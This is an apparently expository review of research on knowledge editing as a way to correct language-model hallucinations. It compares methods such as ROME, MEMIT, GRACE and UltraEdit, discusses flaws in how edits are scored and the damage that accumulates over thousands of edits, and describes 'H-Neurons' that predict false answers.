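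The researchers collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed those that would lead to questions with several right answers. They turned the rest into questions for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model got more than 12,000 wrong. The final test has about 2,000 of these errors per model, over 6,000 in total, from 26 topics. Because each model is tested only on questions it got wrong, its efficacy before editing is zero.

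The researchers compared seven methods. ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. Three others are forms of fine-tuning: FT-L limits how much the weights of one layer can change, FT-M trains one layer on only the words of the answer, and LoRA trains small extra matrices. ICE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged. ICE puts the correct fact into the prompt, and GRACE stores corrections in a separate table and applies them when a similar query arrives.

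The table uses the researchers' own example, in which an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki.

| Score | Test after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the chief scientist? | From lowest to highest: FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE, GRACE |
| Generalisation | Reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Apart from ICE, methods helped slightly or did harm |
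| Portability | Where was the chief scientist born? (and chains of up to six steps) | ICE helped marginally; the others mostly did harm |
| Locality | Who is the CEO? (share of answers unchanged) | Below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral, except with FT-M and ICE |
| Robustness | The user says the answer is wrong, up to ten times | ROME and MEMIT held steady on Llama 3 and Mistral; ICE and GRACE did poorly |

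FT-M scored almost 100% on older tests, but its efficacy here was only about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's efficacy also fell. The two methods with the highest efficacy don't change the original weights, which isn't encouraging for correcting hallucinations by editing weights.

The generalisation scores are harder to interpret because they didn't start at zero. A model that got a question wrong in its original wording sometimes answered another version correctly, as Llama did with Greenland. An edit can therefore damage correct answers to other versions of the question. GRACE did this for every type of question, even though it had the highest efficacy. The unedited models also answered some of the multi-step questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those answers rather than working them out from the single fact. If so, correcting that fact wouldn't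 necessarily change them.

How well a corrected answer held up under repeated objections depended heavily on the model. Llama 2 dropped the corrected answer whichever method had produced it. On the other two models, corrections that ROME and MEMIT had written into the weights held up better than a correction in the prompt.

### Letting the model write its own answer

The near-perfect scores on older tests depend partly on how researchers mark the answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined a common procedure called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator joins the question to the correct answer and runs the model once on the whole text. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from the ones it would have written itself.

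One question in Yang's test is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola". If the edited model would have begun its answer with another first name, teacher forcing still gives it "Horacio" before it predicts the next token, so it may well get "Coppola" right and earn partial credit. The evaluator also checks only up to the length of the correct answer, so anything false that the model would have added afterwards doesn't affect its score.

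Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from three sets of ordinary questions, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. They scored the results in the traditional way and in a more realistic way, where instructions come before the question, the model writes until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the answer. These are the percentage scores for Llama 3 8B after a single edit.

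| Method | Traditional marking | Realistic marking | Realistic marking, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 10.3 |

The paper mainly reports that success falls from about 96% to 38.5%. The 38.5% is an average over six methods on Llama 2, including very low scores for GRACE and for WISE, which adds a separate memory to the model. ROME, MEMIT and FT-M corrected between 55% and 61% of the errors on Llama 2, and ROME corrected 69% on Llama 3. These scores are much lower than the traditional ones, but the three methods still corrected more than half of the errors. FT-M's 61% on Llama 2 is close to the figure in HalluEditBench.

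GRACE, however, came first for efficacy in HalluEditBench and last here. Yang and colleagues found that models edited with GRACE and WISE often gave the right answer and then continued with false statements, so the result depends on how much of the output an evaluator reads. GRACE was also sensitive to the prompt. Adding text before the question, with traditional marking otherwise unchanged, lowered its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

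Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, confirm that how answers are scored can change which method looks best. They made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J. On CounterFact, when the test compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, MEMIT came first with 87%. When the model had to write its answer, MEMIT scored 46%, behind the 51% from simply putting the new facts in the prompt.

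Scores from free writing can also be too high if a computer only searches the output for the target. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the target was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament for over 30 years, and several sentences later that he was born in Rome. The search counted the mention of Rome as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common as the output got longer.

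They also ran the tests on unedited models for comparison. On RippleEdits, a set of questions about the consequences of an edit and about facts that should survive it, unedited GPT-J scored 54% when it wrote its own answers. It scored slightly lower after editing with each of the four methods.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

A model that has learned a new fact should be able to do more with it than state it. Liu and colleagues made two simple changes to the question and tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

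One test added the word "not" to the edited prompts. For example, a CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", the edit target, but give a different answer when the prompt ends in "is not". After MEMIT edits, Llama gave the edit target for 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. The other eight methods gave it for 67–77% of the negated prompts.

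The researchers then reversed the test with a negative edit, which taught the model that her mother tongue is not English. When they removed the "not" from the prompt, Llama still answered with the edit target 81.5% of the time.

One explanation is that these methods act at "Darrieux", before the model reaches "is" or "is not", so the edit promotes "English" in the same way in both sentences. Only later tokens and layers can account for the negation, and the edit doesn't train them to do so.

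The experiment's results are less decisive than they look. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100, so some of the failures may come from edits interfering with one another. The results also varied widely between datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama gave the target for only 4–8% of negated prompts. Weaker edits can't fully explain this, because MEMIT still produced the target for 77.5% of the ordinary prompts there. But editing with negated sentences still caused trouble on that dataset, where MEMIT made Llama give the target for 43.6% of the ordinary prompts.

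The more serious gap is the lack of an unedited model for comparison. An unedited Llama might often write "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", which is a true and natural sentence. It would also help to know how often the unedited model follows "is not" with "French", the answer it gives without the negation. If it did so 60% of the time, it would handle negation about as badly as the edited model, and the edit would explain little of the failure.

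The other test asked the models to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits to facts from CounterFact, Qwen's efficacy was 93.4%, but it called only 37.3% of the statements true. Llama called 64.6% true after MEMIT edits and 76.5% after AlphaEdit edits. On another dataset, MQuAKE, Qwen called 14.9% of the statements true after MEMIT edits, and Llama called 32.8% true.

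The scoring probably makes these figures too low. Liu and colleagues left out statements that a model called true both before and after the edit, reasoning that the edit hadn't changed them. They don't describe leaving out statements that went from true to false, which would count as failures. But scores can also be too high, because the test included no false statements, so a model that started calling every statement true would score 100%. This may be why the EMMET method scored 74.1% on MQuAKE with Qwen although its efficacy there was 38.2%.

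Liu and colleagues conclude that editing exploits shortcuts in the model. They compare it to an adversarial attack, such as making tiny changes to a picture of a panda until an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The comparison is reasonable for edits that only raise the probability of a word, but the large differences between models and datasets suggest that not every edit works this way.

### When the old answer comes back

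An edited model can also give the new answer to the plain prompt but return to the old one when certain text comes first. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call such an edit superficial in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They used three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, and a question containing it. For example, after editing a model to name the BBC as Tim Cook's employer, they wrote "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".

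With the Wikipedia summaries, Llama 3 8B went back to the old answer in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55% after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. With the questions, it did so in 34% to 39% of cases, depending on the method.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often edits fail in general. To build the test, Xie and colleagues edited models with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. An edit chosen at random would presumably fail less often. The test is still useful for comparing methods and for studying what happens inside the model.

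They found that the early layers of the edited models favoured the new answer over the old one at the subject's last token, though less strongly than without the added text. Certain attention heads in later layers then introduced the old answer at the final position. Switching off the most prominent of these heads in Llama after ROME edits reduced the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%.

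Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge, which the edits to earlier MLP layers left unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that many attention heads store facts in their own weights. But all three kinds of added text contain or describe the old answer, so the heads could also be copying it from the prompt. Repeating a third name, such as "Google", before the sentence about Tim Cook would help separate the two explanations. If the edited model often answered "Google", copying would explain much of the effect.

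### Two-step questions in ordinary chat

The evidence so far suggests that edited models can repeat a new fact but make little use of it. Ye and colleagues found a more favourable result with a different kind of test. Earlier tests often gave the model a long phrase to complete, for example one about the job of Thomas Davis Lamb's father, and measured the probability of the right ending, so the model couldn't work through the problem before answering. Ye and colleagues instead asked chat models complete questions in each model's normal chat format and allowed open-ended answers. They made one edit at a time and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

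They describe each kind of fact as a function. One edit moves Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, which changes a single value of the function "country of". The question then asks for the official languages of the station's country:

languages(country(Wanne-Eickel Central Station)) = languages(Switzerland)

The edit supplies the inner value, Switzerland. The model already knows Switzerland's languages and learned in training to combine facts. If that knowledge and that skill both survive the edit, the model can answer a question that was not part of the edit.

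Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it reasoned from the new fact. A reply based on the old fact got zero. The researchers converted the averages to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
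| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 65.8 |

The low scores of the unedited models show that the edits raised the scores. Human raters scored 100 of the replies similarly to DeepSeek, with a correlation of 0.88 for factuality. Most of the replies behind ROME's average of 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B were complete successes or complete failures. The judge gave full marks to 56.7% of them and zero to 24.2%.

Ye and colleagues argue that more capable models make better use of an edit. The scores for ROME and MEMIT rise with capability, but the comparison covers only four models, and the scores for fine-tuning don't follow the pattern. The largest model has about 18 times as many weights as the smallest, but its ROME score is only 16 points higher.

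Writing the answer in steps probably explains much of the success. Among Qwen3.5-9B's correct replies after ROME edits, 81% stated the first fact and then the second. The first step is close to the edited prompt, where ROME nearly always works. Once "Switzerland" is in the text, the second step is a familiar question about Switzerland.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that most editing methods made multi-step answers worse. They used older models. They also checked replies against a correct final answer, while Ye's judge checked whether the reply reasoned from the new fact and could accept a mild additional error. Either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

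Some of the successful replies contain new hallucinations. After the MEMIT edit, Qwen3.5-9B listed Switzerland's four official languages correctly but also placed the station in the canton of Aargau. After another edit changed the original language of the Spanish play *Mariana Pineda* to Tamil, the model called the work a Tamil epic poem. The edits contained neither detail. These invented details make a false fact fit the rest of the reply. A true correction might produce fewer of them because it would agree with the model's other knowledge, but the same tendency could make a mistaken correction very convincing.

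### The same subject, a different question

The chat results and the finding that MEMIT's new answer spreads to other facts about the same subject can both be true of the same edit, though they seem to conflict. ROME has the same problem, for 51–67% of such facts in the three larger models. A model that had learned only to bring up Switzerland whenever it sees the station's name would still list Switzerland's languages and get full marks. A two-step question that goes through the edited fact therefore cannot distinguish this cruder rule from the intended one.

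A question about something else, such as when the station opened, could distinguish them. Ye and colleagues tested such questions only as sentences to complete, comparing the probabilities of two answers. In chat, the rest of the question and the chance to write a longer reply might prevent the mistake. HalluEditBench gives some reason to doubt this, because ROME and MEMIT edits to Llama 3 and Mistral changed more than 60% of answers to other questions about the subject. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since the test recorded only whether an answer changed, not whether it became wrong.

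The chat scores are good evidence that a weight edit can give the model a fact to reason with, rather than only a word to repeat. They are much weaker evidence that the model applies the fact only where it is relevant. This matters for correcting hallucinations because if correcting Greenland's national animal makes the model less reliable about Greenland's capital and population, the edit may cause more errors than it removes.

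How far an edit spreads to other facts about the subject depends on the method. In Llama 3 8B, FiNE left more than twice as many of these facts unchanged as ROME did. Both methods fitted the edit almost perfectly, so the difference came from their built-in biases, as we would expect from the identifiability argument.

### Giving the edit more to fit

An editor could train the model on more than one prompt, adding several wordings of the Greenland question, a negated sentence, a question about what the animal eats and another about the capital. Each added prompt rules out some of the models that would have fitted the original edit.

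*Beyond Memorization*, which tests edits to medical knowledge, found that editing in a short answer often led to superficial changes that generalised poorly. It instead had the model write a rationale for the new fact and used that rationale as the edit target. This improved both efficacy and generalisation across a range of models and editing methods.

Ye and colleagues object that training on many extra examples requires the data and computation that editing was supposed to avoid. That may be acceptable for one important error, but to correct thousands, someone would have to think of the relevant questions about each fact and answer them all correctly.

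## What else changes in the model, after one edit and after thousands?

An edit to one fact can also affect arithmetic, grammar and knowledge of unrelated subjects. To measure this damage, researchers ask the edited model about unrelated facts and run standard ability tests. Two common tests are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Researchers also measure fluency, usually as the variety of word sequences in the output, which falls when a model repeats itself.

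No single measure is enough to show how editing has changed a model. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, made 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with an older method called PRUNE. The model's text remained varied, and its fluency score barely fell, from 635 to 619. But it gave the edit target for only 1% of the edited prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts dropped from 18% to under 1%.

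### The cost of a single edit

One edit does almost no harm to general ability. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 45.9% to 45.8%. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.4% to 15.3%, a difference of about a dozen questions, which could easily be chance.

These tests can easily miss damage to facts related to the edited one. ROME often changes other facts about the same subject, but after an edit about Greenland, for example, MMLU is unlikely to include a question about its capital.

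### How edits add up

The two-neuron layer from the earlier example shows how one edit can undo another. ROME left the second row of the matrix at (0.4, 2.6), which turns the key (1, 1) into (1, 3). Suppose the next correction is for a subject with the key (0, 1), whose second output should be 0. The original layer gave 1, but the earlier edit raised this to 2.6, so the new edit must lower it by 2.6 instead of 1. ROME's formula sets the row to (0.4, 0). This corrects the output for the new subject, but the key (1, 1) now gives (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 3).

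The only second row that satisfies both corrections is (3, 0). It makes the layer map the common key (1, 0) to (1, 3) instead of the original (1, 0). Both edits now work, but the layer now gives the wrong output for a key that is common in ordinary text.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, so two keys usually interfere much less, but the changes still accumulate. If 10,000 edits each add a change of the same size, the total is about 100 times as large as one change when their directions are unrelated, and 10,000 times as large when they all point the same way.

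ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also rely on measurements that go out of date. They estimate the ordinary keys from the unedited model, but edits alter the activations in later blocks, so the model gradually stops producing those keys.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that an editing method needs to keep its measurements of the model up to date as edits accumulate. The method rescales activations and gradients using running averages, which it updates with every batch of edits. After 20,000 zsRE edits, efficacy averaged 84% across three models. It fell to 36% without the rescaling, and to 1% when the researchers kept the rescaling but stopped updating the averages.

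Editing many facts together does less harm than editing them one at a time, because the formula can find a compromise between all their keys. Nearly all of the 10,000 edits that MEMIT made to GPT-J in one batch succeeded. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to the same model with HSE, a method that keeps statistics on past edits. Efficacy was 27% when they made the edits one at a time and 82% when they made them in batches of 20, which required 500 changes to the weights.

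### What models could survive in 2024

Li and colleagues edited models one fact at a time and tested them as the edits accumulated. These are the percentage scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Edits | ROME, MMLU | ROME, GSM8K | MEMIT, MMLU | MEMIT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 45.9 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 45.7 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
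| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 |
| 500 | not reported | not reported | 0 | 0 |

After 50 ROME edits, the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, and after 100 it no longer gave usable answers. On a maths problem about a program's total downloads over three months, the unedited model correctly answered 366. After 50 ROME edits it answered 9, and after 100 it wrote "4." repeatedly. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method called PMET, models responded to any input with an empty string or random characters.

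Models differed widely in how many edits they could take before their test scores fell. Llama 2 kept its scores through 1,000 PMET edits, while Mistral 7B scored zero on all four ability tests after 20. Among models from 160 million to 12 billion weights, the larger ones declined more slowly when edited with ROME, but size made little difference with MEMIT.

Li and colleagues concluded that most methods were suitable for no more than a few dozen edits. Many scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic language improved after 100 edits, but they suspected this was because the models were badly damaged, so a better truthfulness score after editing does not always mean the model has improved.

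### Methods built for long runs

Newer methods last much longer, mainly because they restrict where the changes can go. Liu, Gu and colleagues looked for signs of collapse in the weights by treating each neuron's weights as a direction and computing an "energy" that rises when directions bunch together. Under an inverse-square rule, two neurons at right angles contribute 0.5, and two that are ten degrees apart contribute about 33. They tracked this energy through 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of six methods. Sharp swings in energy coincided with drops in performance, and most of the methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits.

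Their own method, SPHERE, takes the change proposed by another editor, such as AlphaEdit, and weakens the part that lies along the most prominent directions of the original weights. After 15,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3 still gave the target for 90% of the edited prompts. On CounterFact the figure was only 53%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 18% to 5%. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a large change in energy implies some damage to existing outputs, but they don't prove that steady energy prevents damage.

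GEDIT, which Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, protects the directions that ordinary keys use most. It blocks all change along the directions that account for most of the keys' variation (85%, for example) and penalises changes elsewhere. It also adjusts the penalty for each edit. Under formulas like MEMIT's, an edit achieves this share of the requested change:

share = E / (1 + E)

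E is larger when the penalty is weak and when ordinary text rarely uses the key's directions. In the two-neuron example, E is 1.25, so MEMIT made only 56% of the intended change and the output reached 2.11 instead of 3. GEDIT sets the penalty so that E is the same for every edit, which helps difficult edits succeed and keeps easy ones from doing unnecessary damage.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B with GEDIT, the model still gave the target answer for 65% of reworded prompts, while AlphaEdit's scores on edited, reworded and unrelated prompts all fell to zero. Adding GEDIT's protected directions to AlphaEdit raised its score on edited prompts from zero to 78%. GEDIT sometimes changed the layer's outputs more in total than HSE did, yet preserved unrelated facts better, so the location of the changes seems to matter as well as their size.

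Jung, Son and Lim (2026) returned to gradient descent in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. Their method, GLIME, trains on the new fact, a few earlier edits, and pairs of better and worse replies to general prompts. It also removes the part of each update that overlaps with earlier ones. After 1,000 edits with GLIME, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer in its own words for 83% of the edited prompts, compared with 60% with AlphaEdit. Without the reply pairs, direct answers were almost as good, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63% to 1%.

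UltraEdit had by far the longest run, at two million edits. It does no causal tracing. It records activations and gradients at the answer's position for each fact, then calculates one change for a whole batch of facts. In Llama 3 8B, these changes cover 12 matrices with a total of about 700 million weights, or 9% of the model.

| Method | Longest run | Models in that run | Abilities or facts retained |
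|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 5,000, one at a time | Llama-3.1-8B | After 1,000 edits: common sense 72% (was 75%), science questions 77% (80%), following instructions 49% (53%) |
| GEDIT | 10,000, in batches of 1, 20 or 200 | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | Unrelated zsRE questions in Llama 3, with batches of 200: 36.4% (was 37.2%) |
| SPHERE | 15,000, in batches of 100 | Llama 3 8B; Qwen2.5-7B lasted only 5,000 | Maths, logical inference and two kinds of question answering near the original level |
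| UltraEdit | 2 million, in batches of 100 | GPT-J, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | After 20,000 edits to Llama 3: MMLU, sentiment, paraphrase and inference near the original level |

Llama 3 scored 83% on the edited questions after UltraEdit's two million edits, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring seems to involve teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each next one. For the answer "plouguin", the recorded output is "Saintouguin", which has the wrong beginning but the right ending. When another language model judged Llama's free answers after 20,000 zsRE edits, the score was 53%, compared with 90% under the usual marking. For Mistral it was 24% instead of 85%. Yao, Chen and colleagues, who work on editing methods themselves, similarly describe the text that edited models write in practice as unsatisfactory despite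 high benchmark scores.

Llama's score on the unrelated questions rose from 27% to 78% during the two million edits, so this test can't be measuring only what the model kept. Some of the questions may have been about facts that other edits inserted, or the model may have learned the benchmark's style of answer. Gu and colleagues tested general abilities only up to 20,000 edits. They conclude that UltraEdit doesn't increase the risk of hallucination, but none of their four ability tests has the model write open-ended factual answers.

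### How many answers would need correcting?

The UltraEdit benchmark allows a rough estimate. It has 2,008,326 questions based on Wikidata, and the unedited Llama 3 8B scored 27.29% on a sample of 20,000. If the rest are similar, the number of wrong answers is

2,008,326 × (1 − 0.2729) ≈ 1.46 million

This could be too low, because the marking gives credit for partly correct answers, or too high, because some of the expected answers are strange. For example, the expected answer to one question about a person's country of citizenship is "belgie".

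A stronger model would make fewer mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave false answers to about 28% of SimpleQA questions, or 9% with the consistency check. At those rates, it would give about 560,000 false answers to two million questions, or about 180,000 with the check. SimpleQA has a different mix of questions, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Correcting 1.46 million answers would take 146 times as many edits as GEDIT's longest run. UltraEdit made enough edits, but a score of 83% would still leave about 330,000 answers wrong, even by UltraEdit's lenient scoring.

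Computing time is a smaller obstacle. GEDIT made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 1.46 million would take about 73 days at the same speed. Someone would also have to supply the right answers, which at one minute each would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. A database could supply them much faster, but then the model could look them up there without any edits.

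### Storing corrections outside the weights

Some methods store corrections separately and leave the original weights unchanged, so edits can't accumulate in them. The difficulty is deciding when to apply a correction. *MEMOIR*, which adds its own memory module, reports how three such methods performed on Llama 3 after 15,000 zsRE edits.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
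|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 87% | 78% | 98% |

GRACE's trigger is so narrow that it rarely activates on a reworded question. Gu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama 3 scored about 36% on reworded zsRE questions, so GRACE's 28% suggests little or no benefit there. *MEMOIR* (2025) also reports a score of only 2% for AlphaEdit after 15,000 edits, while Liu, Gu and colleagues report 87% with the same model, dataset and number of edits. Different batch sizes could explain much of this gap.

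Storing edits separately doesn't always protect general ability. Jung and colleagues found that GRACE left Llama-3.1-8B's scores on five ability tests unchanged, but WISE reduced the model's instruction-following score from 53% to 21%. Li and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 2 scored zero on four ability tests after 100 GRACE edits. An overly broad trigger could cause this by applying corrections to unrelated prompts.

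*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses features to decide when a correction applies. It attaches transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate the model's MLP layers using many features, only a few of them active at once. For each edit, SCAN traces which features contribute to the old answer, selects those that are active at the subject's last token, and changes what they would add to the output. It then adds the difference to the model's activations, so it is a form of steering.

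SCAN applies a correction when the new prompt's features overlap enough with the stored ones. For example, if the edit has eight features, the prompt has six and they share four, the overlap is 4 out of 10 distinct features, or 0.4. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave the target answer for every edited prompt and 87% of rewordings, and 95% of unrelated prompts passed the locality test. Results were similar for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers report that general abilities, measured by six tests including MMLU and GSM8K, held up through 3,000 edits.

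However, CounterFact's unrelated prompts are about different subjects. A question about Greenland's capital would share the subject's last token with the national animal question, so it might trigger the wrong correction. SCAN also has to trace the features of each new prompt to determine whether to intervene.

Storing corrections separately makes a model harder to run. Li and colleagues point out that standard software for serving language models may not support the extra parts, and that memory use and search time grow with the number of corrections. These methods also don't repair the model itself, so anyone who ran Llama without the stored corrections would get "Arctic fox" again.

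## Are there neurons that cause hallucination in general?

Correcting wrong answers one at a time requires someone to supply each right answer. If a few neurons made a model hallucinate whatever the subject, someone could turn them down once without supplying any answers. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen et al., 2025) came closest to finding such neurons. In each of six models, it identified a set of fewer than one in 1,000 neurons whose activity predicts whether an answer is false. Other researchers have since tested whether these neurons predict false answers elsewhere, whether they cause hallucination, and whether different neurons would work just as well.

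### How to find an H-Neuron

Gao and colleagues started their search by sampling ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. To leave out questions where the result depends on chance, they kept 1,000 that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. Another language model, GPT-4o, then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as those for "arctic fox" in "The national animal of Greenland is the arctic fox".

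The researchers next measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its MLP layer. This contribution is the neuron's activation, a, times its outgoing weights, w. The measure, called CETT, compares the length of one contribution with the length of the whole output:

CETT = |a| · ‖w‖ / ‖output‖

If a layer had only two neurons, contributing (3, 0) and (0, 4), the output would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The neurons would have CETT values of 0.6 and 0.8. These add up to more than 1, so CETT is only loosely a share. It also ignores direction, so a neuron that raises the score for "Polar" can have the same value as one that lowers it by the same amount. The name stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from *ReLU² Wins* (2024), which used the measure to work out how many weakly active neurons a model could skip.

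For each of the 2,000 responses, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens, which gave 4,000 lists of averages. Only the answer-token lists from false responses counted as examples of hallucination. The other lists served as counterexamples, to screen out neurons that are active for any answer or for ordinary sentence-building.

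Finally, they trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise the hallucination lists. It multiplies each neuron's value by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty set most of the coefficients to zero, and the neurons left with positive coefficients are the H-Neurons. The classifier kept about nine of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons.

### Why the penalty leaves so few neurons

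An unrestricted classifier with 458,752 coefficients could fit the 4,000 training examples in countless ways. An L1 penalty narrows the choice by adding λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the error that training minimises.

Suppose that, for one neuron considered on its own, the error is lowest when the coefficient θ equals c, and grows as ½(θ − c)² on either side. If training minimises the sum of this error and λ|θ|, the best coefficient is c − λ when c is greater than λ, and zero when c lies between −λ and λ. With λ = 0.2, neurons with c equal to 1, 0.3 and 0.05 get coefficients of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.

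The more common L2 penalty, ½λθ², would leave the three neurons with coefficients of about 0.83, 0.25 and 0.04. It barely changes near zero, so even weakly predictive neurons keep a small coefficient. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so a weakly predictive neuron gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Researchers call this approach sparse probing. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had used it earlier, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, to look for neurons that respond to recognisable features of text.

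A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. This favours neurons that the model can do without on TriviaQA, so if switching them off does little harm there, that is partly because of how they were chosen.

### How well the neurons predict false answers

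Gao and colleagues tested each classifier on new questions, with equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy in percent for four of the six models, with results for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
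|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |

The last column comes from questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine with a made-up name. The researchers trained the classifiers only on TriviaQA, so the good results in the other columns suggest that the neurons reflect more than the quirks of one dataset. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scores worse than guessing on invented entities.

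An accuracy of 84% is useful for warning that an answer may be false but crude for repairing the model. Suppose that one answer in ten is false and that the classifier is right 84% of the time on both true and false answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 84 of the 100 false ones and 144 of the 900 true ones.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold at which a classifier calls an answer false. AUROC avoids this by asking how often a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct answer. Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For large datasets, it is quicker to rank all the answers from the lowest score to the highest and compute

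AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁ · n₀)

where R is the sum of the hallucinations' ranks, n₁ is the number of hallucinations and n₀ is the number of correct answers. In the example, R is 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, which again gives 5/6.

To find out where the neurons originate, Gao and colleagues took classifiers trained on finished chat models and applied them, unchanged, to the base models behind those chat models. The AUROC scores were well above 0.5 for all six models on three datasets, and the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. In most of the models, later training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of the average neuron. This is good evidence that the neurons acquire their predictive value in pretraining and that standard chat training leaves them largely unchanged. It is weaker evidence of what the neurons do, because a neuron that responds to unfamiliar subjects, for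 example, would predict false answers in a base model too.

### Moving to other kinds of question

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. In Gemma, classifiers using only four to nine neurons again detected hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on the biomedical questions and 0.63 on Natural Questions. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on the biomedical questions, although one trained on the biomedical questions scored only 0.63 on TriviaQA.

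These scores may overstate how well the method works. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so their examples of hallucination could include refusals, which are probably easy to recognise from a model's activations. They also say their results are better than the original ones, but they compare an AUROC's distance from 0.5 with Gao's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity.

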